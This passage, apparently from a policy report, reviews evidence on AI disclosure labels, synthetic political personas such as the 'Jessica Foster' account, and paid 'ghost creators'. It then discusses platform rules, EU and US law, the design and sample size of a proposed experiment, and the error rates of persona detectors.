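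The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy fell by 0.022 points, which could easily be chance, since the reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues call this encouraging because governments could label their AI-written material without weakening it, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes labels will make a persona less politically persuasive.

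However, the British experiment can't show that the article persuaded people despite the label. Every participant read some version of the article, and nobody rated the policy beforehand, so the article may not have changed anyone's view. The American experiment is better evidence on this point because it measured support twice.

Trust can also fall without a visible change in opinion because only part of the loss carries over. Suppose each one-point drop in perceived accuracy lowers support by 0.3 points. A drop of 0.163 points would then lower support by about 0.05 points, well inside the British interval. Labels may therefore appear to reduce trust but not persuasion partly because the experiments were too small to detect how the loss of trust affects opinions.

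The loss of trust may be shrinking. Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short explanation of generative AI first, which reduced the label's accuracy penalty by 0.160 points. That implies a penalty of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. They had expected the explanation to make the label more damaging, and suggest that it instead made AI-written text seem normal. At the time, 53% of those they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure.

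Neither experiment involved a character. The labels showed who had written an argument that readers could judge for themselves, whereas Ruth would learn from a label on Cal that the man speaking doesn't exist. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more personal and human than the fact-based ones they tested. A persona's posts sound like that, so the American result probably understates how much a label would weaken Cal's story about the cows, though it is a better guide to the effect on his argument about milk.

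### Disclosing who is behind an account and what they want

A label that mentions only AI leaves out the operator and the operator's motive, which may matter more to viewers. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied how people judge a campaign that uses AI. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. The description randomly varied whether they would talk to a human or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

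The table gives the effects in points on seven-point scales.

| Judgement | Chatbot instead of human: US | UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outreach is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| The organisation looks worse | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| The outreach threatens one's freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Would avoid such campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
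| Willing to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |

The chatbot lowered the organisation's standing by about 0.4 SD in both countries, but people were as willing to talk to it as to a human. The persuasive aim made people feel much more pressured than the chatbot did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the two together to do more harm than their separate effects added up. They found no clear sign of this in the United States, and in the United Kingdom several of the combined penalties were smaller than that sum.

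Participants in the experiment didn't talk to a campaign, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch didn't measure whether opinions changed. Their results concern the damage to an identifiable sender's reputation from using AI. A party that ran a labelled persona under its own name would probably suffer that damage. The operator of the Jessica Foster account wouldn't, because nobody knows who that is. A disclosure that named the operator could therefore have an effect that an AI label lacks.

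Advertising research also suggests that disclosing a motive matters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The next hype in social media advertising*, showed 233 Americans aged 18 to 34 an Instagram post in which a virtual influencer recommended a coffee brand. The influencer had either a human-looking face or a cartoon version of it, and half the posts began with the hashtag #Ad. Participants rated the post's credibility from 1 to 7.

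| Average credibility | Human-looking influencer | Cartoon influencer |
|---|---|---|
| Without #Ad | 5.24 | 4.45 |
| With #Ad | 3.47 | 3.64 |

The human-looking influencer scored 0.79 points higher than the cartoon without the hashtag, but about the same with it. The hashtag lowered the human-looking influencer's score by 1.77 points and the cartoon's by 0.81. The average drop was about 22% of the scale's range, compared with 4% for the AI label in the British study. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that disclosing payment does more damage than disclosing AI use. Kim and colleagues measured credibility and liking for the post, but not whether participants wanted the coffee.

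They also excluded everyone who already knew the influencer, so their result applies to strangers, and attached followers could well react differently. *Blind trust?* (Breves, Amrehn and colleagues, 2021) treats the bond and the disclosure as interacting factors in how influencers persuade their followers. *Hope You're Not Totally Commercial!* (2022) found that recognising a post as advertising had only a weak overall effect on consumers' responses. The effect came through lower credibility and a worse attitude to endorsements, and the parasocial relationship influenced it. The study interprets the weak effect as a sign that people have come to accept sponsored posts.

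But a paid post still comes from the person the followers like. Ruth could forgive a real farmer for taking money from a tractor company, since farmers need money, but she might not forgive Cal for being neither a farmer nor a person.

### Viewers who know that a video is fake

Deepfakes are a harder test of whether knowledge protects opinions, because the viewer rejects the content itself as false. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and three colleagues examined this with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The experiments ran over about a week in 2021, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026).

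American participants watched either a genuine address by Nancy Pelosi or a fake one in which she seemed to sympathise with the people who stormed the Capitol. Dutch participants saw a moderate Christian Democrat, Sybrand Buma, either as himself or delivering an extreme anti-immigrant speech. People in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the real videos, but the fakes still lowered opinions of the politicians, most of all among their own supporters. Some participants then read a fact-check, which made them believe the video even less but didn't repair the politician's reputation.

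The videos damaged the politicians but didn't change viewers' opinions on the issues in them. Americans who saw the fake Pelosi, for example, didn't become more sympathetic to the riot. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, although a second viewing had deepened it in the American sample.

The most important finding for personas is that correcting a belief does not necessarily correct the feeling that came with it. Foster's followers saw her arm in arm with famous politicians, and they might keep a pleasant impression of those politicians even after learning she was invented. But these experiments tested only bad and very surprising impressions. A fond picture of a president with a soldier would change few of her followers' feelings to begin with, because most of them already liked him.

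### How labels change the way people see unlabelled posts

If some posts carry an AI label, viewers may conclude that the others show real people. Research on fact-checking found a similar problem, which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named the implied truth effect. When some headlines carry a warning, readers trust the rest more because they assume those have passed a check.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested AI labels by asking 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether claims in social media posts were true. Each post had a picture, either human-made or AI-generated. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on the AI pictures, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

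The labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated by AI pictures, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But people in the groups with labels also rejected more true claims illustrated by AI pictures and believed more false claims illustrated by human-made pictures. They apparently used the label as a shortcut for judging whether a claim was true, though a label can't show that. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

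A synthetic persona that escapes labelling can benefit if viewers assume that accounts without a label are real. If 100 of 1,000 political accounts are synthetic and a platform labels 40 of them, 60 of the remaining 960 are synthetic, or about 6%. That is down from 10%, so viewers have reason to be slightly less suspicious of unlabelled accounts. But if they stop being suspicious altogether, they will trust those 60 personas more than they did before the platform introduced labels. Those personas may also be the most carefully made.

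The net effect of labelling depends on how many personas the platform catches. If it labels 40 of 100 equally persuasive accounts and the label makes those 40 accounts 20% less persuasive, the benefit disappears once the other 60 become about 13% more persuasive (40 × 20 = 60 × 13.3). If the platform catches 90, the remaining 10 would have to become 180% more persuasive. No study has measured either percentage for personas. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' data, the gain on false claims with AI pictures and the loss on false claims with human-made pictures were about equally strong statistically, so the side effect on unlabelled accounts may not be negligible.

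### Followers who learn late

The best-documented case of late discovery is a nonpolitical one, an invented sorority recruit named Janie whom the investor Olivia Moore put on TikTok in August 2026. *Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real* (Moore, 2026) is Moore's own account of the experiment. Janie, a shy redhead, gained 1,300 followers within a week. Moore did not label the videos as AI-generated. Roughly 70% of the comments on the first one called Janie adorable, and 30% called her AI. By the second day, Reddit users were listing mistakes, such as a dresser with three drawers in one video and four in another.

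Viewers soon agreed that Janie was artificial, and Moore reports that they became more engaged, criticizing the plot and her technical skill. TikTok's own systems labelled 8 of the 20 videos, with no visible effect on views or comments. At the end, Moore posted a video explaining who she was, and most responses were friendly. One viewer wrote, "I was more invested in this than any real life influencer." *A Fake Sorority Hopeful Took Over RushTok* (Burba, 2026) also draws its main lesson from what happened after the reveal, but it is an interview with Moore.

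This is weak evidence about how people react when a persona is exposed after they have become attached to it. Most viewers seem to have guessed within about three days that Janie was synthetic, so few had time to form a bond with someone they thought was real. Moore's firm invests in AI companies, and she judged the tone of the comments herself. Viewers who felt cheated may have left without commenting. The friendly responses also went to a real person who had owned up and explained herself, which an anonymous political operator is unlikely to do. Janie also never asked viewers to change their minds.

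The reactions to Jessica Foster's exposure are more relevant but even less well recorded. Diaz wrote that her followers "didn't really care much" about the visible errors. His article was one of the first in English to expose her, so it can't describe how they reacted to the exposure. It shows at most that many of them had overlooked mistakes others had spotted.

Some of what happened next suggests that disclosure did not end Foster's appeal. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the account responded to the Washington Post's questions by publishing a new picture of her on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Her Fanvue page received more than 10,000 likes within days, despite its AI label. But those likes could have come from people looking for AI models, and the page made the label less clear by joking that she was "not a robot".

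The exposure could have served as a natural experiment, with researchers counting how many followers left in the following weeks and checking whether the regular commenters came back. Instagram removed the account, so outside researchers can no longer do this, though Meta may still have the records. In November 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined an X account for another AI-made soldier, "Anna Blackwell", who appears to be based on Foster. The account suggests that somebody thinks the formula still works, but it isn't evidence of how Foster's old followers feel.

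Emily Hart's loyal subscribers and the women in the Dutch experiment can't show how disclosure affects people who believed a persona was real, because the subscribers said they had already guessed and the women had known from the start.

Researchers can only guess how attached followers would react to learning that a persona is synthetic. The most devoted might refuse to believe it, but they could also be the angriest, because they have confided the most. The effect on their opinions is even harder to predict. Someone who feels cheated might turn against everything the persona stood for, or might keep the opinions because they have come to feel like their own.

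### An experiment on all three kinds of disclosure

The table shows what researchers have measured so far.

| When people learn | Effect on trust or the bond | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| On first contact | None in Gallegos and colleagues' study, a small loss in Wang and colleagues' | No detectable change in either study |
| On every post, from the start | Bond develops about as it does with a human (Dutch experiment) | Not tested |
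| After attachment | Anecdotes, mainly from Moore | Not tested |

One experiment could fill the gaps. Like the eight-week chatbot study by Velez and colleagues, it could give participants four weeks of use before any persuasion begins. Volunteers would follow a small private feed in an app, with posts from several consenting human creators and one invented character. The feed would be private so that only people who have agreed to take part see the character.

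For the first four weeks, the character would post only about daily life. For the next eight, one version would also argue for a position on a single issue, while a placebo version would keep posting only about daily life. A random half of the people assigned to the political version would see an AI label on every post from the first day, and the rest would see none. The study should use several characters, each in a labelled and an unlabelled version.

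Before seeing the character, participants would state their views on the issue and several others. At weeks 4 and 12, the researchers would use separate sets of questions to measure the bond, trust in the character, and opinion on the issue. They would wait until the end to ask whether participants thought the character was real. The answers should not determine who stays in the analysis, because people who notice a label differ from people who don't, and dropping either group would undo the randomisation.

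The debriefing can also test the effect of exposure after attachment. Everyone in the unlabelled group has to learn the truth eventually, so the researchers can randomise when they learn it. Half would learn it at week 12 and the other half at week 14, and the researchers would question both halves just before the second half found out. Any difference between them in bond, trust or opinion would be an effect of exposure. This design would deceive half of the group for two weeks longer.

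Consent is harder than in an ordinary survey. The Reddit experiment's subjects never agreed to take part, but researchers running this test would need to tell volunteers in advance that the feed may include AI-made characters and political persuasion, withholding only the details. This warning would make everyone a little more suspicious, so the label would probably appear to have less effect than it would among unsuspecting followers. The chatbot study had the same limitation, since its participants knew they might encounter persuasive content.

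The debriefing should explain which claims were invented, give the best arguments on both sides, and let people withdraw their data. Some participants may be upset to lose a character they liked, so the researchers should offer a contact person and check on them a few weeks later. To avoid pushing public opinion in one direction, half of the characters could argue for the policy and half against it. The issue should not be on a ballot during the study.

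Testing whether a label weakens persuasion requires estimating the difference between the labelled and unlabelled characters' effects, not just checking whether each effect is statistically significant. Suppose that each group has 1,570 people, that the unlabelled character shifts views by 0.10 SD (interval 0.03 to 0.17), and that the labelled one shifts them by 0.06 SD (−0.01 to 0.13). Only the first effect is significant, which could be mistaken for evidence that the label worked. But the difference between the effects is 0.04 SD, and if each character has its own placebo group, the interval around that difference runs from −0.06 to 0.14. The data would be compatible with a label that did nothing.

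### How many people the experiment needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect, which they call 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold for false positives, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.1 SD, about what the human influencers achieved, requires 15.7 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group.

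Detecting whether a label halves that effect takes a much larger sample. The standard design has four groups, or cells: a political and a placebo character, each with and without a label. The effect to detect is now 0.05 SD, the difference between 0.10 SD without the label and 0.05 SD with it. Halving the effect to detect quadruples the number of people needed in each cell. The comparison also involves four averages instead of two, each with its own random error, which doubles that number again. The study therefore needs 8 × 1,570, or about 12,500 people in each cell and 50,000 in all.

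Asking people for their views before the study reduces these sample sizes considerably, because most of the variation in opinions afterward was already there and researchers can adjust for it. If *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later answers, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − *r*².

The chatbot study shows how much using people's earlier answers helps in practice. Its main comparison had about 1,150 people in the stealth group and 1,410 in the others. Without earlier answers, the standard error (the typical chance error in an estimate) would have been about 0.040 SD. Velez and colleagues reported 0.018, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.89 between earlier and later answers and cuts the required sample by almost four fifths. They also assigned people to groups in matched blocks and measured opinion with several questions, both of which help.

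| Correlation with earlier answers | Remaining share of the sample | Per group, to detect 0.1 SD | Per cell, to detect a label that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier answers | 100% | 1,570 | 12,560 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1,180 | 9,420 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 800 | 6,400 |
| 0.89 | 21% | 330 | 2,640 |

At the highest correlation, the four cells need about 10,600 people who finish the study. In the chatbot study, 81% of participants answered the final survey. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 13,000 people.

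The three-group design described above needs fewer people because it leaves out the labelled placebo character. Leaving it out is reasonable if an AI label on a character who never mentions the fuel tax doesn't change anyone's view of the tax. The researchers can then compare the labelled and unlabelled political characters directly, which takes about 1,320 people in each group at a correlation of 0.89. With a placebo group of the same size, they would need to start with about 4,900 people for about 4,000 to finish. That is more than in most studies of virtual influencers and close to the 4,716 people in the field experiment with human influencers.

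The delayed debriefing would split the unlabelled group into halves of about 660. With the same correlation, the experiment could detect a change in opinion of about 0.07 SD after exposure. It could therefore show whether debriefing removes most of a 0.1 SD effect, but would probably miss a smaller reversal.

All of this assumes that the persona shifts views by 0.1 SD. If the true effect is 0.03 SD, the middle guess for a single account, a label that halves it reduces it by 0.015 SD. Detecting that would take about 70,000 people per group without their earlier answers, or nearly 15,000 with good earlier answers. Hardly any funder would pay for this, and the result would matter little for one account because the effect is already close to zero without the label.

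The effect on the bond is much easier to study. If a label weakened attachment by 0.2 SD, about the gap between the real Ava and the edited version that still looked human, 390 people per group would be enough to detect it, even without measuring attachment beforehand. Researchers couldn't do that anyway, because participants have no feelings about a character they haven't met. But they could ask how attached participants are to influencers they already follow, which would help to account for people who bond easily.

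Platforms could get a partial answer without inventing any personas. When a platform is about to label a batch of existing accounts, it could label some, chosen at random, immediately and the rest a fortnight later, then compare how many followers leave, keep watching or keep commenting. This would be the first randomised evidence on disclosure among people who had chosen to follow a persona. The platform would also have to survey followers to learn whether their opinions changed, and followers of the accounts labelled later would go without the label during the delay.

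## Choosing and enforcing platform rules

A platform that finds a synthetic political persona can label it, show it to fewer people, stop it from earning money, or remove it. TikTok, Meta, YouTube and X all have rules that would justify at least some of these steps. In the known cases they have mostly removed the personas, usually under spam rules written for a different problem.

### What the platforms' rules require

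TikTok's rules are the most detailed. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, includes its Community Guidelines, which require creators to label AI-generated posts that show realistic-looking people or scenes. If they don't, TikTok may add a label, restrict the post or remove it, depending on the harm it could cause. Cartoon styles need no label.

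TikTok's guidelines also ban posing as a fake person "with the goal of misleading people", and they treat using automation to run many accounts as spam. They separately ban covert influence operations, which TikTok defines as networks of accounts that work together to mislead people. One part of this ban could apply to a single account, because it covers hiding an account's real identity or intent in order to influence an election. Another rule forbids AI content that shows "a political endorsement or condemnation that never happened". TikTok probably had celebrities in mind, but the rule could also cover an endorsement by an invented nurse, since someone who doesn't exist can't have endorsed anyone.

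The label rule applies to posts, not characters. A real soldier who adds an AI-generated fighter jet behind herself needs the same label as someone who runs an account for an invented soldier, so followers can't tell from the label whether the soldier is real. A notice on the account that the person shown does not exist would solve this, but TikTok's guidelines don't require one.

TikTok also bans paid political advertising, including disclosed ads and payments to creators for political posts. Politicians and parties can't take part in its earning programmes. As worded, that rule wouldn't stop an invented voter, who isn't a politician, from earning money on posts that praise a candidate.

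Meta told the New York Times that users must disclose photorealistic AI posts or face penalties, according to The Star. But Meta's disclosure rule, as introduced in 2024, covered only realistic video and audio and left still images to Meta's own detection. If that is still so, Jessica Foster's operator did not have to label her photographs. Meta bans networks of fake accounts that hide who runs them, but Instagram lets people post under a pseudonym.

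YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic synthetic material since 2024. It labels videos on sensitive subjects such as elections more prominently, and it does not let mass-produced, repetitive videos earn advertising revenue. X bans deceptive fake accounts and misleading synthetic media, and it requires parody accounts to identify themselves. In March 2026, X announced that creators who posted undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict would be suspended from revenue sharing for 90 days. That penalty would affect a persona shown in a war zone but not an invented farmer who complains about a fuel tax.

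Operators who want to deceive people won't label their own posts, so platforms also look for hidden marks. TikTok reads Content Credentials, a standard for embedding a record of a file's origin. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reports that in July 2026 TikTok announced tests of a system to find accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine. According to ChannelX (2026), the announcement concerns accounts "dedicated to" such spam, so a persona that mostly posts selfies and occasionally mentions immigration may not qualify.

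### What the platforms did about the known accounts

| Accounts | Action | Reason the platform gave |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica Foster, Instagram | Removed the account | Broke its policies; no rule named |
| 304 pro-Trump accounts, TikTok | Began removing them | Spam |
| Iranian "soldiers", TikTok | Removed 52 accounts | Not a covert operation, perhaps a trend |
| Political AI avatars, YouTube | Reviewed the channels and terminated some | Spam and deceptive practices |
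| "Ghost creators" (hired actors), YouTube | Terminated 20 channels | Spam |

None of the platforms publicly gave the invented person as the reason for a removal, although TikTok has a rule against such personas. Spam is easier to establish because a platform needs evidence of volume and repetition, not of an intent to mislead. But spam rules miss careful operators such as Foster's, who posted less often than many real people do.

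Most of these removals followed enquiries or reports from journalists. That may make the platforms look more passive than they are, because journalists rarely write about the accounts that automated systems stop. TikTok reports that it blocked the creation of more than 2 billion spam accounts in 2024. The known cases are accounts that got past those systems, so they can't show how often the rules work.

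### The law in December 2026

Suppose Nina, a retired teacher who supports a political party, created Cal, the fictional dairy farmer. She makes his videos with AI, posts them by hand, earns nothing from them and has no contact with the party. Very few laws would require her to tell Ruth that Cal isn't real.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the most obvious candidate. It requires makers of generative AI tools to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose them. The article's original start date was 2 August 2026, but lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give tools already on the market until 2 December to begin marking. Both dates have passed.

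Nina probably has no duty to disclose. The Act exempts people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, and it defines a deepfake as content that resembles *existing* persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Cal resembles nobody in particular. A regulator might argue that his farm resembles existing places, but a picture of him shaking hands with a prime minister would be a much clearer deepfake. Nina's AI tool should have put a hidden mark in the video whatever her motives, but Ruth will learn of it only if the platform reads and displays it.

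The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires a political message to carry a label naming its sponsor if a political actor is behind it or if somebody pays for it, produces it in-house or spreads it as part of a campaign. It doesn't cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity. If the party employed Nina, the regulation would require it to name itself as the sponsor but not to disclose that Cal is invented. Because of the regulation, Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU, which gives campaigns a reason to seek influence through posts that don't look like adverts.

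The United States has no federal law on AI in political advertising, and in 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write rules specifically for AI. Researchers counted more than 200 AI-made adverts in the 2026 midterm campaign, with over $100 million in spending behind them (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

Several state laws appear to cover Cal but may not. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", AI-made people who look human and aren't recognisable as anyone real. Cal fits that definition, but the law applies to adverts for goods and services. California's bot law forbids using an automated account to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. Nina posts by hand, so Cal probably doesn't count as a bot. More than half of the states regulate election deepfakes,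 mostly to protect real candidates from false depictions.

| Law | Nina alone, unpaid | Party staff run Cal |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, hidden marking | Yes, through the toolmaker | Yes, through the toolmaker |
| EU AI Act, deepfake disclosure | No | Only if Cal counts as a deepfake |
| EU political advertising regulation | No | Yes, must name the party |
| US federal law | No | No duty to disclose AI |
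| New York, synthetic performers | No | No |
| California, bots | Only if the account is automated | Only if the account is automated |
| California, AI in political adverts | No | Yes, if the post counts as a committee's advert |
| State election deepfake laws | Mostly no | Mostly no |

From January 2027, another California law will require large platforms to detect standard origin marks and tell users about them. The platform would then have to tell users about Cal's mark, if it survives editing and reposting. Until then, TikTok's label rule, which applies to unpaid hobbyists as well as campaigns, requires more of Nina than any of these laws.

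### Human creators who hide who they are or who pays them

An operator can also invent a supporter without generating a face, by paying a real person to play one. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) describes "Drew", who presented himself on TikTok as a struggling young man near Dallas and complained about the cost of living. One video got nearly 3 million views. He later admitted that he didn't live in Texas and that he had been paid for all of it. A progressive group had paid him and more than 100 other creators up to $30 a post.

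The "ghost creators" that Semafor exposed in September 2026 were similar. The trade publication Digiday defines a ghost creator as someone who makes content to a brand's detailed brief, usually under a pseudonym. Semafor found a political version on YouTube, where "William", "Omar" and others presented themselves as independent commentators while reading scripts that appeared to come from a language model. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold." In a few months the network got 45 million views and more than 90,000 comments. The detection company Riddance AI thought the comments came largely from real people.

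Tani traced the network to Caleb Chan, whose company Virelox advertised for hosts at $26 a video. Chan denied working for campaigns or accepting political sponsorship, and the motive seems to have been advertising revenue. One host, "Felmon", attacked Trump until his videos started getting fewer views, then reappeared on a pro-Trump channel. According to Riddance, the network used real actors to avoid YouTube's AI labels.

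These hosts kept the same names and characters for months, so viewers could grow attached to them as they would to a synthetic persona. But labeling William's face as AI would be false, so YouTube had to use its spam rules. YouTube terminated the 13 channels named in the report and seven related ones, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026).

Other creators use their own names but hide who pays them. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, posed as a political consultancy and emailed 60 American political influencers, offering $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate who suited their politics, on condition that they didn't reveal the payment. Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) reports that 21 were interested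 and raised no objection, five refused and two asked questions. The other 32 apparently didn't answer.

The title of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) overstates the result by putting the share of influencers who "agree" at 35%. Those 21 of 60 people had only expressed interest by email. In 12 follow-up calls, nine influencers or their representatives confirmed that they would hide the payment, though one talent manager later disputed that this amounted to accepting. Nine out of 60 is 15%, and because the sample is so small, the confidence interval runs from about 8% to 26%. Nobody made a video or received money, but a campaign that wanted ten such videos could evidently get them with a few dozen emails.

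Hiding the payment is often legal. The Federal Trade Commission requires influencers to disclose a paid relationship when they recommend a product, as Indicator notes, but no federal rule requires this when they recommend a candidate. A few states have such rules, and one influencer in the sting challenged the fake consultants by citing Missouri's. California investigated undisclosed posts by influencers paid by Tom Steyer's campaign for governor. The campaign told Semafor that it had instructed them to disclose and that they were responsible for doing so. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) reports that the state closed the case without fines.

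TikTok's total ban on paid political posts may make concealment worse, because a creator who discloses a payment admits to breaking the rules. The Nightly's *The new dark money* quotes an agency whose creators disclosed payment on about 97% of their political posts, with TikTok as the exception. Allowing disclosed paid posts would remove the incentive to hide payment, but would probably also bring more paid politics to the platform.

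When a human influencer hides being paid, followers are misled about the influencer's motive. This may matter more than a synthetic persona misleading them about whether the influencer exists, since disclosing payment seems to damage credibility more than disclosing AI use does. A platform that labels generated faces but ignores hidden payments may therefore be addressing the smaller problem.

### Four measures and three kinds of account

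*Labelling* rests on the assumption that followers would react differently if they knew the persona was artificial. The label experiments provide some evidence that labels affect trust, but little that they affect persuasion.

*Limiting reach* means keeping an account out of recommendations, on the assumption that influence depends on how many people see its posts. By the very rough estimate given earlier, people who see a single recommended post could account for about half of the minds an account changes. Ending recommendations would prevent those changes but not the ones among regular followers, who include everyone attached to the persona.

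*Cutting off earnings* relies on the operator wanting money and does not address the audience. Felmon's change of sides suggests that operators often do want money, but the measure would not deter Nina or a government. A platform also controls only its own payments and links, whereas Foster's income came from adult subscription sites.

*Removal* makes sense only if the account does enough harm to outweigh what its followers lose, and if the operator can't easily come back. The second condition is doubtful. New accounts appeared with Foster's pictures, and Chan had already boasted of surviving the loss of 95% of his channels one January.

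| Measure | Openly virtual political character | Photorealistic persona run for profit | Network posing as a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Helps when others repost its clips | Needed on the account as well as the posts | Doesn't show that one operator runs it all |
| Limit reach | No reason to | Until the operator adds the label | Effective, since most viewers aren't followers |
| Cut off earnings | Only for hidden political payments | Removes the motive | Only if the motive is money |
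| Remove | No reason to | If the operator removes the label or returns | Best choice |

An openly virtual character deceives nobody, so a platform only has to keep the disclosure attached when someone copies a clip. Limiting the reach of everything with an AI label would be a mistake, because it would punish honest operators and give the others another reason to hide their use of AI.

For a persona like Foster or Emily Hart, a platform should start by putting a notice on the account that the person shown does not exist. At the same time, it should stop payments and block links to paid pages. If the operator evades the notice, the platform should remove the account. It should also send the notice directly to existing followers, who may rarely look at the account's profile. If the platform removes the account without explanation, loyal followers can easily conclude that it silenced a real soldier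 for her opinions, and those who had confided in her would lose contact without learning that she did not exist.

Few viewers can have bonded with a network's interchangeable characters, so removing them does little harm. If a platform instead labeled 304 accounts separately, each viewer would have to work out that the accounts belong together. After removing a network, a platform should publish a list of the network's accounts and notify people who interacted with several of them.

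### What a 1 per cent error rate means

All of these measures require a way to tell personas from people. Suppose a platform runs a detector over a million accounts that post about politics, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are synthetic personas. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the personas and mistakes 1% of the real people for personas.

The detector finds 9,000 personas and correctly clears 99% of the 990,000 real people, but it flags the other 9,900 as personas. More than half of its labels would therefore be wrong. That share depends heavily on how common personas are.

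| Share of accounts that are personas | Personas caught | Real people mislabelled | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

In the middle row, 95% of the labels would be right only if the detector mislabeled no more than about 0.05% of real people, or one in 2,000. Scanning accounts repeatedly mislabels more people. If the detector mislabeled 1% of real users each week, independently of earlier weeks, 41% would get a false label within a year. The actual share would be lower, because a detector tends to mislabel the same people each time.

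Human review can greatly reduce the number of wrong labels. Suppose that reviewers check all 18,900 flagged accounts, clear 95% of the real people and confirm 90% of the personas. They would label 8,100 personas and 495 real people, so the share of wrong labels would fall to about 6%. At ten minutes per account, the work would take 20 people about a month. But the smooth skin or odd lighting that caused the detector's errors may also mislead reviewers, who would then clear fewer real people.

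A platform could also check only the accounts that reach many people. If 20,000 of the million accounts had large audiences, a 1% error rate would affect about 200 real people, few enough to contact individually. TikTok already has human moderators review videos again once they have many views. A person wrongly flagged could prove they are real on a live video call with the platform's staff, without publishing their name. As generated video improves, that check will become less reliable, and platforms may have to ask for identity documents.

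Wrongly labeling a real person's account as synthetic harms that person more than leaving a synthetic persona unlabeled helps its operator. Telling a woman's followers that she doesn't exist is insulting, and her political opponents would quote the label for years. When the evidence is uncertain, a platform should limit recommendations of the account while it checks, and add the label only after a human reviewer has confirmed that the persona is synthetic.

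### Objections

Anonymous political speech has a long history. The *Federalist Papers* appeared under the name "Publius", and in 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A notice that a character is invented doesn't reveal who runs it, so Nina could stay anonymous. Readers also knew that Publius was a pen name, whereas Ruth thinks Cal is a farmer. The objection to a notice is stronger for a dissident who describes her own life from behind a generated face, because a notice that she doesn't exist would be false. The platform should label only her face as artificial. Even then, it would have to know something about her, and a government could demand that information.

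Satirists object that a label spoils the joke. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after a challenge from the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. The EU's AI Act allows a lighter disclosure for evidently satirical work, and a parody notice in the account name avoids labeling each post. But an operator can claim after exposure that a persona was satire all along. Foster's operator, for example, could say that her speech at a "Border of Peace Conference" was a joke. To assess such a claim, a platform can check whether the operator ever told the audience it was satire, and what the operator was selling them.

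Someone who has lost the ability to speak may use a clone of their old voice, and someone with a facial injury may prefer an avatar. TikTok exempts generic text-to-speech from its label rule but requires a label when AI audio mimics a real person, with no exception for people who clone their own voice. These users are real people with their own opinions and lives, so a notice about invented people should not apply to them, but a detector would flag them more often than other users. Platforms should let them register an avatar or voice in advance so that they don't have to appeal every time.

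Finally, malicious operators will evade any rule, since they can remove hidden marks or hire people. A human actor costs $26 a video, only about $25 more than the cheapest AI avatar. If a video gets 250,000 views and earns $2 per thousand, which are both plausible guesses, it brings in $500, and the actor's fee is about 5% of that. A rule aimed only at generated faces would therefore push the more professional operators towards hiring actors.

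Rules about coordination and money are harder to get around, because they apply to both human actors and AI avatars. Riddance linked Chan's channels through their shared music, repeated phrases and links to one another's pages. YouTube found seven channels beyond those in Semafor's report, presumably in much the same way. The method would have worked just as well if every host had been AI-generated.
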